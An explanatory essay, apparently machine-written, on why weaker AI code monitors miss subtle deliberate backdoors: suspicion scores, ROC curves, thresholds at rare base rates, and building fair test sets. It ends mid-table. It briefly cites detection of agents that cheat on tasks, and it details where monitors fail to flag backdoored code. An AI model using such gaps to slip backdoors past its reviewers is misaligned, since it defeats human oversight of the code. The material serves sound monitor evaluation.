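# Why weaker AI monitors miss subtle backdoors in code: overlapping suspicion scores

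## What a suspicion score is and what overlap means

A suspicion score is a number a language model gives to a computer program after reading its code. A higher number means the model rates the program as more likely to contain a deliberate flaw. Ideally, every sabotaged program would score higher than every innocent one. When the model is weak, many sabotaged programs score no higher than innocent ones, so the two groups' scores overlap.

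Such scores matter because AI models now write more code than people can read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. AI writes 75% of new code at Google, according to a figure cited in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI writes about 80% of the code that enters the codebase, according to its deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

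So AI models do much of the code review. At Anthropic, several AI reviewers check each proposed change, and the company keeps human review for regulated or critical code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. That reviewer is the same underlying model as the code writer. Reviewing everything with the best model is expensive, so the first reviewer is often a cheaper or older model.

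*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked about changes in their own reviewing, 71% said it had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This leaves machines with more of the line-by-line reading, which is where a subtle flaw would show up. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not.

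### The terms

The author is the person or model that wrote the code. The monitor is a model that reads someone else's code and judges whether it is flawed on purpose. A backdoor is a deliberate flaw that lets a program pass ordinary tests but makes it give the wrong result on some particular input. An honest program has no deliberate flaws, though it may contain mistakes.

To act on suspicion scores, someone has to pick a threshold, and the monitor flags every program that scores at or above it. The catch rate is the share of backdoored programs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest programs it flags.

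Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that flags everything catches everything. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy in each pair, and showed the models one design at a time. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy designs, which sounds excellent until one learns that it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of the buggy designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones, and is plainly the better reviewer. (Mahmud's "false rejection rate" corresponds to the false-alarm rate, except that it counts correct designs where a test for backdoors counts honest ones.)

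Meta already uses a score with a threshold in its code review. Its Diff Risk Score ranks each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of all changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The threshold depends on how much Meta trusts the source of the change. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify for the automated route, but for some automated sources with clean records, the safest 50% do. The Diff Risk Score predicts accidents, while a suspicion score is meant to separate programs by what their authors intended, which is harder.

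### Why tests and reading leave doubt

Tests cover a finite number of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on one that nobody tried. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in code that nobody had sabotaged. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes for 500 real software problems, and 85.0% of them passed every hidden test. For each passing fix, an AI auditor then tried to write a new test that the fix would fail and the known correct fix would pass. It succeeded for nearly a third of them, so only 58.2% of the 500 fixes survived both the hidden tests and the audit.

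Some tests check less than their users think. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an earlier study of AI code review and found that the published test code for one benchmark defined its checks but never ran them. All 533 entries labelled correct passed, and so did 252 labelled buggy. Once Farrag made the checks run, no entry labelled buggy passed, and 26 of those labelled correct failed. In a second benchmark, the checks ran, but 35 of 40 buggy programs still passed.

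A backdoor is worse than any of these cases, since surviving ordinary tests is part of its definition. Someone has to read the code.

Reading the code has a different problem, because the same flaw can arise on purpose or by accident, and the code may not show which. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 real flaws and classified flaws partly by "genesis", meaning how the flaw got into the system. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* summarises the first division under genesis as intentional versus inadvertent.

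Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. It became public in April 2014 after about two years in the code. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked whether someone had inserted it deliberately and wrote, "My guess is accident, but I have no proof." The programmer responsible called it a "simple programming error", according to techpartner.news' *Heartbleed coder*, and a reviewer had also missed it. Anyone could inspect the code, but that could not settle whether the flaw was deliberate.

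Suppose one programmer forgets a check and another leaves out the same check on purpose, and the two files come out identical. A monitor that sees only the code has no basis for scoring them differently, however capable it is. Most pairs of programs are not identical, though, and a stronger monitor may find a difference that a weaker one misses.

### An example with 200 programs

Suppose a monitor reads 100 programs without backdoors and 100 with them, and gives each a low, middle or high suspicion score. The numbers here are invented.

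| Suspicion score | Honest programs | Backdoored programs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 30 |
| Middle | 22 | 30 |
| Low | 70 | 40 |

The monitor has some skill, since a program with a high score is much more likely to be backdoored than one with a low score. But 70 of the 100 honest programs can each be paired with a different backdoored program that has the same score (40 pairs at low, 22 at middle and 8 at high).

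If the monitor flags only high scores, it catches 30 of the 100 backdoored programs and raises 8 false alarms, for a catch rate of 30% at a false-alarm rate of 8%. If it also flags middle scores, it catches 60% at a false-alarm rate of 30%. If it flags low scores too, it flags every program, so the scores no longer help distinguish backdoored programs from honest ones.

The 40 backdoored programs at the bottom of the scale have the same score as 70 honest programs, so any threshold flags either all 110 or none of them. A finer scale would help only if the monitor tended to give the backdoored programs in that group higher scores than the honest ones. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves gives the ROC curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, is a single number that measures how well the scores separate backdoored programs from honest ones.

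Experiments since 2023 have found overlap of this kind when a weaker model scored a stronger model's code.

Where to put the threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues wrote down the trade-off for OpenAI's reviewer, which should report the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C(saved) is the cost a correct finding avoids, C(human verification) is the cost of having a person check the finding, and C(false alarm) is the damage a wrong finding does. They chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool. Someone who fears one catastrophic backdoor would set C(saved) far higher, and the formula would then favour a lower threshold.

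P(correct) also depends on how common backdoors are, which is easy to miss in the example because half of its programs are backdoored. There, 30 of the 38 programs with high scores are backdoored. If only 1 program in 100 were backdoored, a set of 1,000 would contain 10 backdoored programs and 990 honest ones. Flagging high scores would then catch 3 backdoored programs and raise about 79 false alarms. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are the same as before, but only about one in 27 flagged programs would be backdoored.

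### Two sources of overlap

Overlap can arise because backdoored programs score too low or because honest programs score too high, and the two problems need different fixes. Suppose an improvement to the monitor changes only the scores of honest programs, so that all 100 now score low. Flagging middle and high scores then produces no false alarms but still catches only 60% of the backdoored programs. If instead the honest scores stay the same and the 40 low-scoring backdoored programs move up to the middle, the same threshold catches all 100 backdoored programs, with the false-alarm rate still at 30%. Reducing false alarms makes a monitor easier to use and may make a lower threshold practical, but it doesn't by itself raise the score of a backdoored program that the monitor rates low.

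A backdoored program may score low because the monitor misses the flaw, or because it notices the flaw but mistakes it for something harmless. Outright misses are now fairly rare with ordinary bugs. Eleven of Mahmud's 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. Farrag had six small current models judge short programs, and they accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones when they gave only a verdict. These figures can't be assumed to hold for backdoors, because existing tests could expose most of the bugs and nobody had written them to get past a reader.

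Honest programs score too high for more varied reasons. Some are just unusual. Mahmud's models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, some of them for using legal language features. In other cases the models misapplied the rules of the hardware language or invented a requirement that was not in the specification. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models underrate correct code written by people, and suggests that such code looks less natural to them than model-written code. If that is right, honest code that a person writes in an odd style will tend to get a higher suspicion score.

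Other honest programs score high because they are defective. In Farrag's experiment, the models at first seemed to reject 10.6% of correct programs. Farrag then searched for inputs that would make the rejected programs fail, covering every program that at least one model had rejected. Many failed, some on integer overflow or negative remainders that the benchmark's tests had never tried. For 29 of the 39 programs in one group of newly confirmed defective programs, a model that rejected the program had correctly named the defect. With the labels corrected, the false-rejection rate fell to 3.7%. That figure may be slightly low, because Farrag searched the accepted programs less thoroughly, and some still counted as correct may be defective.

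Correcting labels in this way would not reduce a backdoor monitor's false alarms. A program with an accidental bug has no backdoor, so flagging it counts as a false alarm even when the monitor accurately describes a real defect.

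## How to obtain suspicion scores and measure their overlap

In the example, the 200 programs already had suspicion scores. In practice, someone first has to get these scores from a language model, and a crude method can obscure a difference between backdoored and clean programs that the model had partly detected.

### Three ways to get a score

The most direct method is to ask the monitor to rate, say from 0 to 10, how likely a program is to contain a deliberate flaw. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a similar prompt for spotting AI agents that cheat on their tasks. GPT-5.4 reads the record of an agent's work and writes a suspicion score between 0 and 1, guided by four bands (0.0–0.1, 0.2–0.4, 0.5–0.7 and 0.8–1.0). This method works with any model, even one available only through a chat window.

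Keeping only the monitor's likeliest rating also discards information. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the monitor gives one program a 55% probability of a 2 and 45% of a 7, and another program 95% of a 2 and 5% of a 7. If the software keeps only the likeliest rating, both programs score 2. Weighting each rating by its probability gives 4.25 and 2.25. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss as a primary reason why a model's separate ratings of two answers can disagree with its choice between them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models judge pairs of texts that people had already ranked. The probability-weighted average beat the likeliest answer in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and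 test sets.

Another method is to ask the monitor whether the program contains a deliberate flaw, yes or no, and read the probabilities of the two answers. The score is P(yes) − P(no), which runs from −1 to 1. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested how models interpret the ordinary meaning of language, gives the reason for using the difference. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so a low probability of "yes" doesn't imply a high probability of "no". If the monitor gives "yes" 30% for two programs, but "no" 60% for one and 20% for the other, the scores are −0.3 and 0.1. Differently capitalised versions of "yes" should count together. The exact formula may not matter much, since the four that the study compared tracked human judgments about equally well.

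*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared stated ratings with probability-based scores. Models scored answers to general questions one at a time, and a method succeeded if it gave the better of two answers the higher score. With Llama 3.3 70B, average accuracy was 76% for stated ratings from 1 to 10, 75% for the probability of "yes" and 80% for the probability-weighted rating. With Qwen3 14B, the figures were 74%, 78% and 64%, so no method was best for both models. Prometheus, a model trained to judge, didn't follow the prompts for the probability methods and got almost nothing right with them. Anyone who uses token probabilities should first check that most of the probability falls on the expected answers.

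The probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1. This lowered their correlation with graded ratings but does not affect a ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Rounding the probabilities would distort the curve, because scores such as 0.9991 and 0.9987 would become tied.

Code has been studied less than chat answers. *Functional Entropy* (2026) covers a related task, estimating whether Java programs are correct. The probability a model gave to "true" separated correct from incorrect programs with an AUC of up to 0.687 (guessing would give 0.5), while stated confidence reached only 0.55 to 0.62. This favours probabilities, but the errors were accidental, unlike backdoors, and the models were judging programs they had written themselves.

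Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. Written reasoning is another problem, because a model that has just argued for a rating puts nearly all its probability on that rating. Wang and colleagues found that a brief explanation cut the spread of GPT-4o's ratings by more than half. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the probability-weighted rating from 72.7% to 79.3% on one benchmark. This benefit may not carry over to code monitors, because tracing what a program does on an unusual input takes more reasoning than choosing between two chat answers, and a monitor that never traces the input may find nothing suspicious. It is therefore sensible to test a monitor with and without written reasoning on the same programs.

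The remaining method is to ask several times and average the scores, because a model's answers vary from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the majority, and on one task 56% did. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens) to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so clearer cases should need fewer repeats.

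Ratings also vary when a model scores the same answer repeatedly. When Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings of each answer, the most consistent models gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Averaging several ratings reduces this variation and makes the scale finer. The mean of three whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 can take 31 values instead of 11.

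Averaging can't fix an error that the model makes every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses the mean of three ratings as each score, but checks the model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. A monitor that overlooks a backdoor in all three runs will give it a consistently low score. Averaging can also hide a flaw that the monitor notices only occasionally. If a monitor gives a program a rating of 1 in nine runs and 9 in the tenth, when it notices the flaw, the mean is 1.8. Taking the highest rating would keep the 9, but it would also keep any high rating that an honest program received by chance. The individual ratings are worth storing so that both methods can be tried later.

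### Ties and coarse scales

Stated ratings produce many ties. Girrbach and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, rating answers on a scale from 1 to 5, rated the better answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. On a scale from 1 to 10, 27% were tied. The weaker InternLM2.5 20B gave tied ratings to 69% of pairs on the five-point scale.

A finer scale is a limited remedy because models don't use most of it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and the three it used most made up 78–92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in ratings. When they replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share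 of tied pairs rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The models often preferred one text even when their ratings tied. When GPT-4o's most likely ratings for two texts were the same, the probability-weighted rating picked the better text 72–73% of the time. Some of the overlap in stated ratings is therefore an artefact of the rating method, and a better readout of the same model would remove it.

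It is less clear how fine the scale should be. Dai and Wang found that confidence scores from 0 to 20 distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than scores from 0 to 100 in every model they tried, and that 0 to 5 was worst. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found that scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 came slightly closer to human ratings than 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. The results don't directly conflict, because Dai and Wang measured how well scores separate two groups, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured distance from a human average. A suspicion score needs to separate backdoored code from clean code, which gives some reason to prefer 0 to 20 over 0 to 100, though neither experiment tested backdoor detection. A scale centred on zero seems a poor choice, since the models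 over-rated toxicity on it, probably because they treated zero as "neutral".

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models mark answers to hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer varied by up to 56 percentage points between models, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 29 points. A threshold chosen for one monitor and prompt may therefore not suit another. For example, if a new prompt adds one point to every rating, the ROC curve stays the same, but a fixed threshold of 7 now also flags everything that used to score 6.

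### Answers that no program can read

Some replies contain no usable score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists the usual kinds: a word instead of a number, a number outside the scale, a range such as "7–8", and reasoning that reaches the length limit before the score appears. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes another kind, in which the model returns a correctly formatted but empty reply.

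*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that about 24% of one model's verdicts were unreadable, but almost none of another's were. Forcing the replies into a fixed format made at least 99.8% of verdicts valid for every model.

Dropping unreadable replies is safe only if they are about equally common in both groups. *Inside the Unfair Judge* checked this before excluding them and found that failures stayed below 3% for every model, with each kind about as common for altered inputs as for unaltered ones. Suppose that, in the 200-program example, 10 of the 40 low-scoring backdoored programs had produced no readable score. Dropping them would raise the catch rate for middle and high scores from 60% to 67%, even though the monitor had not improved. A careful tester reports how many replies failed in each group and recomputes the result with all of them counted as misses.

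The software that reads the replies can also fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which a model graded 200 answers and the software reported 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The software had searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". The mistake was noticed because a very small model seemed to have perfect accuracy. Before computing anything from suspicion scores, it helps to count how often each value occurs and read some replies at both ends of the scale.

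### Drawing the ROC curve and computing its area

Computing the curve from the scores takes a few lines of arithmetic. The threshold starts above the highest score, where the monitor flags nothing, and moves down one step at a time. In the 200-program example, it stops at four places.

| Scores flagged | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| High | 8% | 30% |
| Middle and high | 30% | 60% |
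| All | 100% | 100% |

Each row is a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical, and straight lines join the points into a curve. If a monitor scored programs at random, its curve would on average follow the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top.

The AUC is the sum of the areas of three strips under the line. The strip from 0% to 8% is a triangle with area 0.08 × 0.30 / 2 = 0.012. The strip from 8% to 30% has area 0.22 × (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.099, and the strip from 30% to 100% has area 0.70 × (0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.560. The total is 0.671.

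Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a backdoored program with an honest one. The backdoored program scores higher in 4,860 pairs, the two tie in 3,700, and the honest program scores higher in 1,440. Counting each tie as half a success gives (4,860 + 1,850) / 10,000 = 0.671. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists rating scans for signs of disease. It holds however the scores in each group are distributed.

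More than a third of the pairs in the example are ties because the scale has only three steps. Hanley and McNeil point out that joining a few points with straight lines tends to underestimate the area that a continuous scale would give. In their own example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-level scale. The straight-line area was 0.893, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

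A coarse scale also limits the choice of threshold. In the example, no threshold gives a false-alarm rate between 0% and 8%. To get a rate of 1%, someone would have to flag a random one in eight of the programs with high scores, which would catch fewer than 4% of the backdoored programs.

Another 200 programs would give a somewhat different area. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

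SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (b − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (b × h) }

Here A is the AUC, b the number of backdoored programs and h the number of honest ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random backdoored programs both outscore one random honest program. Q₂ is the chance that one random backdoored program outscores two random honest ones. Hanley and McNeil found that Q₁ ≈ A / (2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A² / (1 + A) work well for many shapes of score distribution. For the example these come to 0.505 and 0.539, and the formula gives

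SE = √{ [0.221 + 99 × 0.0546 + 99 × 0.0886] / 10,000 } ≈ 0.038

Counting Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the scores also gives a standard error of 0.038. A 95% confidence interval for the AUC therefore runs from about 0.60 to 0.75. The monitor is clearly better than chance, but it would be hard to distinguish from a moderately better one. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 programs of each kind for each monitor. Fewer are enough if both monitors score the same programs and the analysis compares the monitors program by program.

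### Two overlapping bell curves

What an AUC implies at a particular threshold depends on the shape of the ROC curve. The standard model comes from radar-era signal detection. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, described an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, credits them with the ROC graph.

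When the model is applied to code, honest programs are the noise. Their scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of backdoored programs follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The curves coincide when d′ is 0, which makes the monitor useless, and they overlap less as d′ grows.

The AUC is the chance that a random backdoored score exceeds a random honest one, or in other words that the difference between them is above zero. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean here is d′ and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Writing Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x,

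AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For the catch rate, let α be the false-alarm rate that someone is willing to accept. The threshold must sit at the point z that only a share α of honest scores exceed, so z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). For α = 1%, z is about 2.33. A backdoored program's score exceeds z when its deviation from its own mean is greater than z − d′, and the chance of that is

Catch rate = Φ(d′ − z)

| d′ | AUC | Catch rate at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 10% |
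|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2% | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 14% | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 46% | 75% | 96% |

This monitor has a high AUC (0.92), but at a 1% false-alarm rate it misses almost two-thirds of backdoors. AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high to use in practice.

The model can also be used to estimate how much averaging repeated ratings helps. Suppose d′ is 1 for a single rating, and each group's scores have a variance of 1, half of which is noise that changes from run to run. Averaging four runs cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.125. The standard deviation falls to √(0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.79, which raises d′ to about 1.26 and the AUC from 0.76 to 0.81. With unlimited runs the AUC would approach only 0.84, because averaging doesn't remove the differences in how the monitor rates programs within the same group.

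Real curves rarely have exactly equal widths. In a companion paper, Swets found that measures that allow the widths to differ best fitted measured ROC curves. Backdoored scores may well be more spread out than honest ones if the monitor detects some backdoors and misses others. Suppose the honest curve is 0.7 times as wide as the backdoored one, a ratio within the range Swets commonly saw. An AUC of 0.76 then corresponds to a catch rate of 22% at 1% false alarms, more than double the rate with equal widths.

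### A monitor that either finds the flaw or misses it

A monitor reading code might either work out exactly what a backdoor does and be nearly certain, or notice nothing at all, which would be unlike listening for a faint signal. Suppose it finds the backdoor with probability p and then scores the program higher than any honest program. When it misses the backdoor, it scores the program as it would an honest one.

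To reach a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold has to drop into the range of honest scores. It then flags every backdoor the monitor found, plus a share α of those it missed:

Catch rate = p + (1 − p)α

For the AUC, a found backdoor always outscores an honest program, and a missed one does so half the time (counting ties as half). The area is p + (1 − p)/2, or

AUC = (1 + p)/2

A find-or-miss monitor with p = 0.52 has the same AUC (0.76) as the bell-curve monitor with d′ = 1, but their catch rates can differ greatly.

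| False-alarm rate | Bell curves, d′ = 1 | Find-or-miss, p = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
| 1% | 9% | 52% |
| 10% | 39% | 57% |
| 50% | 84% | 76% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the find-or-miss monitor catches nearly six times as many backdoors as the bell-curve monitor. The bell-curve monitor catches more only when the false-alarm rate exceeds about 27%, when people would have to reread more than a quarter of all honest code. AUC alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a monitor is useful. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss an alternative, the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and show how to calculate confidence limits for it.

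The shape of a measured curve shows which model fits better. On ordinary axes, bell curves of equal width produce a smooth curve that rises from the bottom-left corner and gradually flattens. The find-or-miss model produces a vertical jump up the left edge to height p, then a straight line to the top-right corner. The difference is easier to see after converting both rates to z-scores with Φ⁻¹. Bell curves of equal width then give a straight line with a slope of 1, and those of unequal width give a straight line with a different slope. The find-or-miss model gives a curve that is almost flat on the left and turns upward on the right.

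Two points are enough for a rough check of which model fits the 200-program example. Under the bell-curve model, both points should give about the same d′. The z-scores of 30% and 8% differ by 0.88, and those of 60% and 30% by 0.78, which is fairly close. Under the find-or-miss model, both points should give the same p, but solving the catch-rate formula for p gives 24% at the first point and 43% at the second, a poor match.

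Outside the high-score group, 30 of the 70 backdoored programs have middle scores, compared with 22 of the 92 honest ones. If the high group contained all the backdoors that the monitor found, the remaining backdoored and honest programs should have the same distribution of scores. The monitor therefore seems to give somewhat higher scores to some programs whose backdoors it hasn't identified. A straight line through the two converted points gives a smoothed AUC of about 0.70, slightly above the 0.671 calculated from the coarse scale.

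The find-or-miss model is an old idea, which Swets calls the high-threshold model. Swets rejects it because curves from experiments on perception and memory, and from medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and lie detection, were close to straight lines on z-score axes. This evidence matters, but the clues in most of those tasks are matters of degree, whereas a monitor that has found a backdoor can identify the input that triggers it, which has no equivalent in weather forecasting. A real monitor may well find some flaws outright and give others only slightly raised suspicion scores. Its curve would then rise steeply at the left edge before bending over like a bell-curve monitor's.

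### When backdoors are rare

The left edge of the curve matters so much because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 programs are backdoored. A 1% false-alarm rate on the 9,990 honest programs produces about 100 false alarms, so even if the monitor caught all 10 backdoors, only about one in 11 flagged programs would be backdoored. At that false-alarm rate, the find-or-miss monitor with p = 0.52 would catch about 5 of the 10, and the bell-curve monitor with d′ = 1 would catch about one.

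Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If a share π of all programs is backdoored, C is the catch rate and α the false-alarm rate, then

P(backdoored, given flagged) = πC / [πC + (1 − π)α]

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do, and expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed numbers were guesses, but the conclusion holds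 even if they change a lot.

In the 10,000-program case, half of the flagged programs will be backdoored only if the false-alarm rate is about a thousandth of the catch rate. The find-or-miss monitor meets this condition when its threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, where it catches about 5 of the 10 backdoors and raises about 5 false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the bell-curve monitor with d′ = 1 catches about 1% of backdoors, so it will usually find none of the 10.

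A monitor can be useful even when only a small share of its alarms are genuine. Someone who reads all 105 or so programs that the find-or-miss monitor flags at 1% finds half the backdoors by reading about a hundredth of the code.

### Why 100 honest programs can't fix a 1% threshold

A small test can estimate the AUC fairly well because the calculation uses every program's score. A 1% threshold is harder to estimate because it depends on the few honest programs with the highest scores, which means only one program in a sample of 100.

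If someone scores 100 honest programs and sets the threshold at the highest score, the monitor flags exactly one of them, for a measured false-alarm rate of 1%. The true rate depends on how unusual that one program is. It exceeds r only if all 100 programs score below the level that a share r of all honest programs reach or exceed, which has probability (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. That probability is 2.5% when r is 3.6%, and 97.5% when r is about 0.03%. So in 95% of such tests, the true false-alarm rate is between about 0.03% and 3.6%. Among 9,990 honest programs, that range corresponds to between about 3 and about 360 false alarms.

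The catch rate at that threshold may be just as uncertain. For the bell-curve monitor with d′ = 1 it could be anything from under 1% to 21%. For the find-or-miss monitor it would stay between 52% and 54%, because its found backdoors are far above the threshold wherever it lands. (These ranges leave out the further error from testing on a limited number of backdoored programs.)

Finding no false alarms in 100 programs also proves little. If the true false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold is 1%, the monitor will flag none of the 100 in about 37% of tests, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%.

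The standard error of a measured false-alarm rate is √[α(1 − α)/n], where α is the true rate and n is the number of honest programs. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error is 1 percentage point with 100 programs, 0.3 points with 1,000 and 0.1 points with 10,000. With 10,000 programs, a measured rate of 1% means the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, provided the test programs resemble the code the monitor will read.

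## How to assemble honest and backdoored programs for a fair test

A larger test reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the honest and backdoored programs differ in some way besides the backdoor. If the backdoored programs are longer, for example, a monitor that gives every long program a high score will produce a good ROC curve without detecting any backdoors.

Most of the evidence on how to assemble these programs comes from research on vulnerabilities, which are usually accidental flaws that leave software open to attack. Researchers in that field have built large collections of flawed and repaired code, and several of their early results turned out to depend on how they had built the collections.

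### How PrimeVul lowered earlier scores

StarCoder2, a language model for code, once appeared fairly good at finding vulnerabilities, with an F1 score of 68% on BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) cites a count in which only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable in the BigVul collection really were. BigVul's builders had applied the label to every function that a security fix changed, but such fixes often alter surrounding code too. Ding and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test data had exact copies in the training data, as did 18.9% of those in another collection, CVEFixes.

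PrimeVul is a collection of functions drawn from four older collections and cleaned up. It excludes copies, including those that differ only in spacing. A function is labelled vulnerable only if it was the only function a fix changed, or if the US vulnerability database pointed to it. Manual checks of samples found 86% of labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. The older code is used for training and the newest for testing.

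On PrimeVul, the same StarCoder2 model scored 3%, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised this only to 18%. Part of the drop comes from the rarity of flawed code rather than from the cleaning, because F1 tends to fall when flawed code is rarer, and only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, compared with about 4.5% of BigVul's. PrimeVul's other main measure is the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when its threshold allows at most 0.5% false alarms, which doesn't depend on how rare vulnerable functions are. StarCoder2 missed 69% when trained and tested on BigVul, and 90% when trained and tested on PrimeVul. Its catch rate therefore fell from 31% to 10%, so much of the apparent gap between the two groups' scores had come from the collection rather than from skill at finding flaws.

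### Pair each flawed program with an honest version of itself

The honest programs in a test should do the same jobs as the backdoored ones. If the backdoored programs handle passwords and the honest ones sort lists, a monitor may separate the two groups just by giving higher scores to code that involves passwords, even if it can't detect backdoors. If the topics were reversed, the same bias would hide a monitor's real ability to detect them. Pairing each backdoored program with an honest version of itself puts the same topics in both groups.

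PrimeVul includes pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. It can also flag both, clear both or flag only the repaired version. In 2024, GPT-4 got 13% of pairs right when it reasoned step by step, while random guessing got 23%.

Newer models have not done much better when they see one function at a time. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs, and the models got between 7% and 18% right. It also tested them on four other published sets and on 1,000 pairs drawn from several sources. The table gives the results for four of the models.

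| Model | PrimeVul pairs right | 1,000 pairs: right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% |
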